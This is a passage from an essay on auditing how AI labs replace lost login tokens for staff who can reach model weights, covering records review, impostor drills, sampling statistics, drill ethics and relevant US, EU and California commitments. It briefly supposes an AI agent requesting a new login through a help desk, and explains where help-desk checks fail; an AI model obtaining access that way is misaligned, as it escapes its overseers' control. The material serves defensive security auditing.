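A lab may say that it replaces tokens in person and that a new token can't approve anything for three days. An auditor can check this by comparing the lab's written rules with its records, and then with what staff do when someone asks for help. Amft and colleagues made a similar comparison for websites, but they had to work from outside. An auditor with inside access can also read internal procedures and logs. That would answer Anthropic's complaint that RAND reviewed its security without access to its internal systems.

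### From written rules to drills

The auditor starts by collecting every procedure that can give someone a new token or let them log in without one. These include the help desk's instructions, the contractor's version of them, the break-glass procedure and the rules for recovering keys. The auditor needs the versions that applied during the period under review, because a lab could improve its rules once it knows an audit is coming.

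Two auditors can then separately rewrite the procedures as statements that a record could contradict, such as "the agent called the manager before enrolling the token". Amft and colleagues had two researchers classify the help pages, settle disagreements as they came up, and recheck earlier pages whenever they added a category. If the auditors read a rule differently, help-desk agents probably do too.

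The auditor should next sample past token replacements, using the identity provider's list of newly enrolled tokens rather than the help desk's tickets, because someone who bypassed the procedure may never have opened a ticket. If the identity provider lists 1,012 replacements and the help desk has 1,000 tickets, the auditor should first look at the 12 without tickets. Break-glass uses should be rare enough for the auditor to check every one.

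Past records mostly show how staff treat honest people, so the auditor runs drills to see how they treat an impostor. In a drill, someone with the lab's permission asks for a token they aren't entitled to.

A rule enforced by software may need only one or two drills, while one that relies on a help desk agent's judgement needs many more. Suppose the lab's software is meant to stop the help desk from replacing tokens for people who can reach the weights. An agent can try to replace the token of a consenting employee in that group, and the software will very likely respond the same way next time. The auditor then checks whether the block covers every account in the group and who can lift it.

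Finally, the auditor compares the recovery rule with what staff do in practice. If staff are laxer than the rule, there is a way into accounts that the lab's documents don't show. If they are stricter, the protection may disappear when those people leave. Rules and practice can also agree and both be weak. A help desk that always asks for an employee number, as its instructions require, still lets in anyone who knows the number. The auditor therefore has to check both that staff follow the rule and that the rule is as strong as the login it replaces.

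### The evidence to request

For each replacement or emergency login in the sample, the auditor can ask for the following.

| Evidence | What a failure looks like in the records |
|---|---|
| Who approved it | The requester and approver are the same person, or the approver was on leave or had just received a new token |
| Which proof the agent accepted | The entry is blank, reads only "verified", or has a later time than the enrolment |
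| Who received a notice | The notice went only to the mailbox that received the recovery code, or arrived after someone had used the token |
| How long it took | The agent finished in four minutes, although the procedure requires a call to the manager and a visit to a desk |
| When the old token stopped working | The old token, or a session opened with it, stayed active for days |
| What the new token could reach at once | The owner could open or approve access to the weights during the waiting period |
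| Why someone used an emergency account | The login has no matching incident or review, or nobody changed the credential afterwards |

These records are most useful when they come from systems that different people control. If a ticket records a desk visit, the building's door log should show that the employee came in. If the agent says they called the manager, the phone system should have a record of it. An administrator who can replace tokens and edit the logs could make a false record look complete, so the auditor should ask who can change or delete each log.

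Many gaps have innocent explanations, such as a busy agent who did the check but forgot to record it. The auditor can settle some of these cases by calling the employee on the number in their personnel file and asking whether they lost a token that day. If the employee says no, the lab should treat the case as a possible intrusion.

### What a sample can show

Suppose the auditor runs 60 drills and the help desk refuses every time. If the true failure rate is p and the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

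(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A help desk that passes all 60 drills could still fail about one time in 20. If its failure rate were any higher, 60 drills would expose at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When no failures occur, dividing three by the number of drills gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Drills, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
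|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With a 5% failure rate, an impostor who calls 20 different agents has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the calls are independent. The drills should therefore also test whether a refused request alerts anyone. If the next agent can see that someone failed the check an hour ago, the impostor gets far fewer useful attempts.

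The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 60 calls reach only six agents, ten calls each, and each agent either always follows the rule or never does. The auditor then has only six independent results, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 4.9% to 39%. The drills also have to be representative. Sixty calls on weekday mornings are weak evidence about a contractor's night shift, when there may be no manager to call.

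Past records are too few to establish a low failure rate for a small group. The earlier estimate for 50 people with access to the weights was about ten replacements a year, so a lab would need about six years to collect 60. Ten replacements without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. For this group, the auditor should read every record and rely more on drills and on testing the software block.

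Sampling is also a poor way to find a single intrusion. If one of 1,000 replacements in a year went to an impostor, a random sample of 60 would have a 6% chance of including it. But a computer can check all 1,000 for missing tickets, missing notices and impossible times. The auditor can then use the sample for checks that need a person, such as listening to recordings of calls.

### Why expected drills give flattering results

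An agent who suspects that a caller is an auditor will probably check more carefully. Suppose agents skip the identity check for 10% of ordinary callers but only 1% of callers they think are testing them. If an auditor runs 60 drills and the agents recognise them all, they have about a 55% chance of passing every one. The auditor would then report a failure rate of at most 5%, when the true rate for ordinary callers is 10%.

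Agents may recognise a drill because the lab has announced a "security testing week", because the calls all come from the same number, or because the first agent has warned the others. This is less likely if the lab spreads the drills over several months and varies who calls and what they ask for.

Drills give misleading results mainly when agents can distinguish them from real requests, so a lab doesn't have to keep the drills secret. It can tell its agents that drills take place all year. If agents can't identify which requests are drills, they have to treat every caller as a possible test, and real callers get the same careful check.

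The auditor can check whether agents follow the procedure more closely in drills by comparing the drills with ordinary calls from before the audit. If agents called the manager in all 60 drills but in only 80% of replacements the previous spring, the 80% is the better guide to normal practice.

### Consent and limits

A drill involves deceiving the person who answers the phone, often a fairly junior employee of a contractor. Amft and colleagues got an ethics board's approval for a similar deception. An auditor needs permission from both the lab and the contractor, and from any employee whose name the caller uses. Local law may also restrict recording the calls.

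The agents can't agree to a particular drill in advance without spoiling it, but the lab can tell them that drills will happen, what the auditor will record and who will see it. Soon after each call, the auditor should tell the agent it was a drill, even if the agent passed. The caller shouldn't threaten the agent's job or invent a dying relative, even though a criminal might, because these tactics cause real distress and the auditor can learn most of what they need without them.

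The auditor should report results by team or procedure and leave out names. An agent who expects to be fired for a mistake has a strong reason to hide it, and a prompt report from that agent may be the lab's first warning of a real intrusion. It would also be unfair to blame the agent when the software allowed a reset without a completed check.

Letting agents withdraw their results could distort the failure rate. If agents fail three of 60 drills and withdraw those results, the report will show no failures in 57 drills. The auditor can avoid this by removing an agent's details but keeping the outcome in the total.

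A drill must not give the tester real access to the lab's systems. The auditor can use an account that looks normal to the help desk but has no permissions, or stop the process before the new token starts working. At least one senior person at the lab should know about each drill and be able to stop it. Staff need a way to reach that person without the caller's help, since an intruder who gets caught could claim to be running a drill.

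The lab also has to protect itself from its auditors' mistakes. In a project that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts about the risks of letting outside evaluators test AI models. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, lists seven categories of risk, including stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

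Giving a security auditor a lab account adds another recovery route to the access graph. If the account belongs to an outside firm that resets passwords by email, the lab's audit has introduced an email fallback. The auditor's notes would also help an intruder, so it is safer for auditors to read the most sensitive records on the lab's machines and take away only their conclusions.

### The White House Accord

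A lab can hire an auditor itself. Outsiders who want to press for an audit can cite a White House agreement, an EU code and a California law. All three are broad enough to justify questions about account recovery, but none appears to require a specific test of it.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

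Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. They haven't set a date for the auditors to finish.

The internal controls mostly concern how models behave, covering their capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The White House said the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Mascellino's summary mentions neither account recovery nor staff access to weights, so an auditor could probably do everything the accord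 requires without speaking to the help desk.

But an auditor could reasonably include account recovery under the rule about models accessing systems. An AI agent that can read a mailbox or message a help desk could, in principle, request a new login as a person could. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). They could add recovery to those standards, or each company could put it in the minimum standards due in January.

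Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism seems right. For example, a firm that designed a lab's help-desk procedure shouldn't test it, and an auditor who is expert in model behavior may know little about identity checks.

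### The EU code and California's SB 53

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI, or they can choose another way. The code's security chapter applies to the most advanced models, those the EU considers a possible "systemic risk". According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the chapter requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, and also covers insider risks.

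The chapter's list of security measures includes MFA for people who can reach unreleased weights and a review of their permissions at least every six months. The list doesn't mention account recovery, so a lab could follow it by requiring a hardware token from everyone with access and still replace lost tokens over the phone.

Two general principles in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) help to fill this gap. Companies that sign the code accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, and that they should continuously assess whether their safeguards work. A lab probably cannot assess a hardware-token rule properly without testing the process that replaces the tokens.

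The European Commission also has more power to request information than an auditor does under the White House Accord. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model. That power would seem to cover a lab's token-replacement records, at least where the security of the weights bears on systemic risk.

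California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 doesn't mention account recovery either. It doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must describe how they use third parties to assess their safeguards.

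The law could still help enforce a promise about recovery. If a lab's framework says that nobody can remotely replace a token for an employee with access to the weights, the lab has to follow that rule, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Outsiders therefore have a reason to ask for specific commitments, though the lab's lawyers may prefer vague ones because of the same penalty.

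SB 53 is less useful for learning about failures. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that catches an impostor who has just been issued a token probably wouldn't have to report the incident under that rule.

### What a lab can publish

Labs have a real reason to keep recovery procedures private, because a published script would help callers like those the FBI and CISA describe.

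The contrary argument goes back to the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The same test is useful for account recovery. If a lab requires the employee to appear in person and compares their face with a record from their first day, an impostor who knows this rule still has to look like the employee. But a procedure that relies on asking for the manager's name stops working once someone finds out the question. If a lab can't safely reveal even the general kind of proof it accepts, it may need to require a better kind of proof.

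Secrecy still makes sense for many details, such as who the approvers are, where the safes are and which alerts the security team watches. Hiding these slows an intruder even when the main check is sound. An assessor usually doesn't need to publish them, because outsiders care about whether recovery is weaker than login and whether anyone independent has tested it.

A lab could answer those questions in a short statement covering:

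- whether recovering an account that can reach the weights takes proof at least as strong as the normal login
- who tested this and when, and any other business they do with the lab
- how many drills the auditor ran, how many failed, and how many agents took part
- whether the audit covered contractors, break-glass access and key recovery
- how many exceptions to the rules remain, and when the next test is due

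None of this describes the procedure. Desai similarly argues that readers of an audit report need to know which safeguards the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and how much confidence the results deserve. The full report can go to the board committee and, where the law allows, to a regulator.

Labs could handle the secret details of account recovery the way SB 53 handles redactions. The law lets a developer remove details from its published documents to protect its cybersecurity, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A similar note about recovery would let readers know that a lab has a procedure it won't describe, which they couldn't tell from a document that doesn't mention recovery.

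The number of failures is the hardest item to publish because a lab may worry that it will attract attackers or make the lab look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. The lab can reduce the first risk by fixing the weakness and repeating the drills before publication. The second risk depends partly on whether readers understand the numbers. One failure in 60 representative drills is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, while no failures in ten is consistent with a rate of up to about 26%, so the first result is stronger evidence of good recovery even though it includes a failure.
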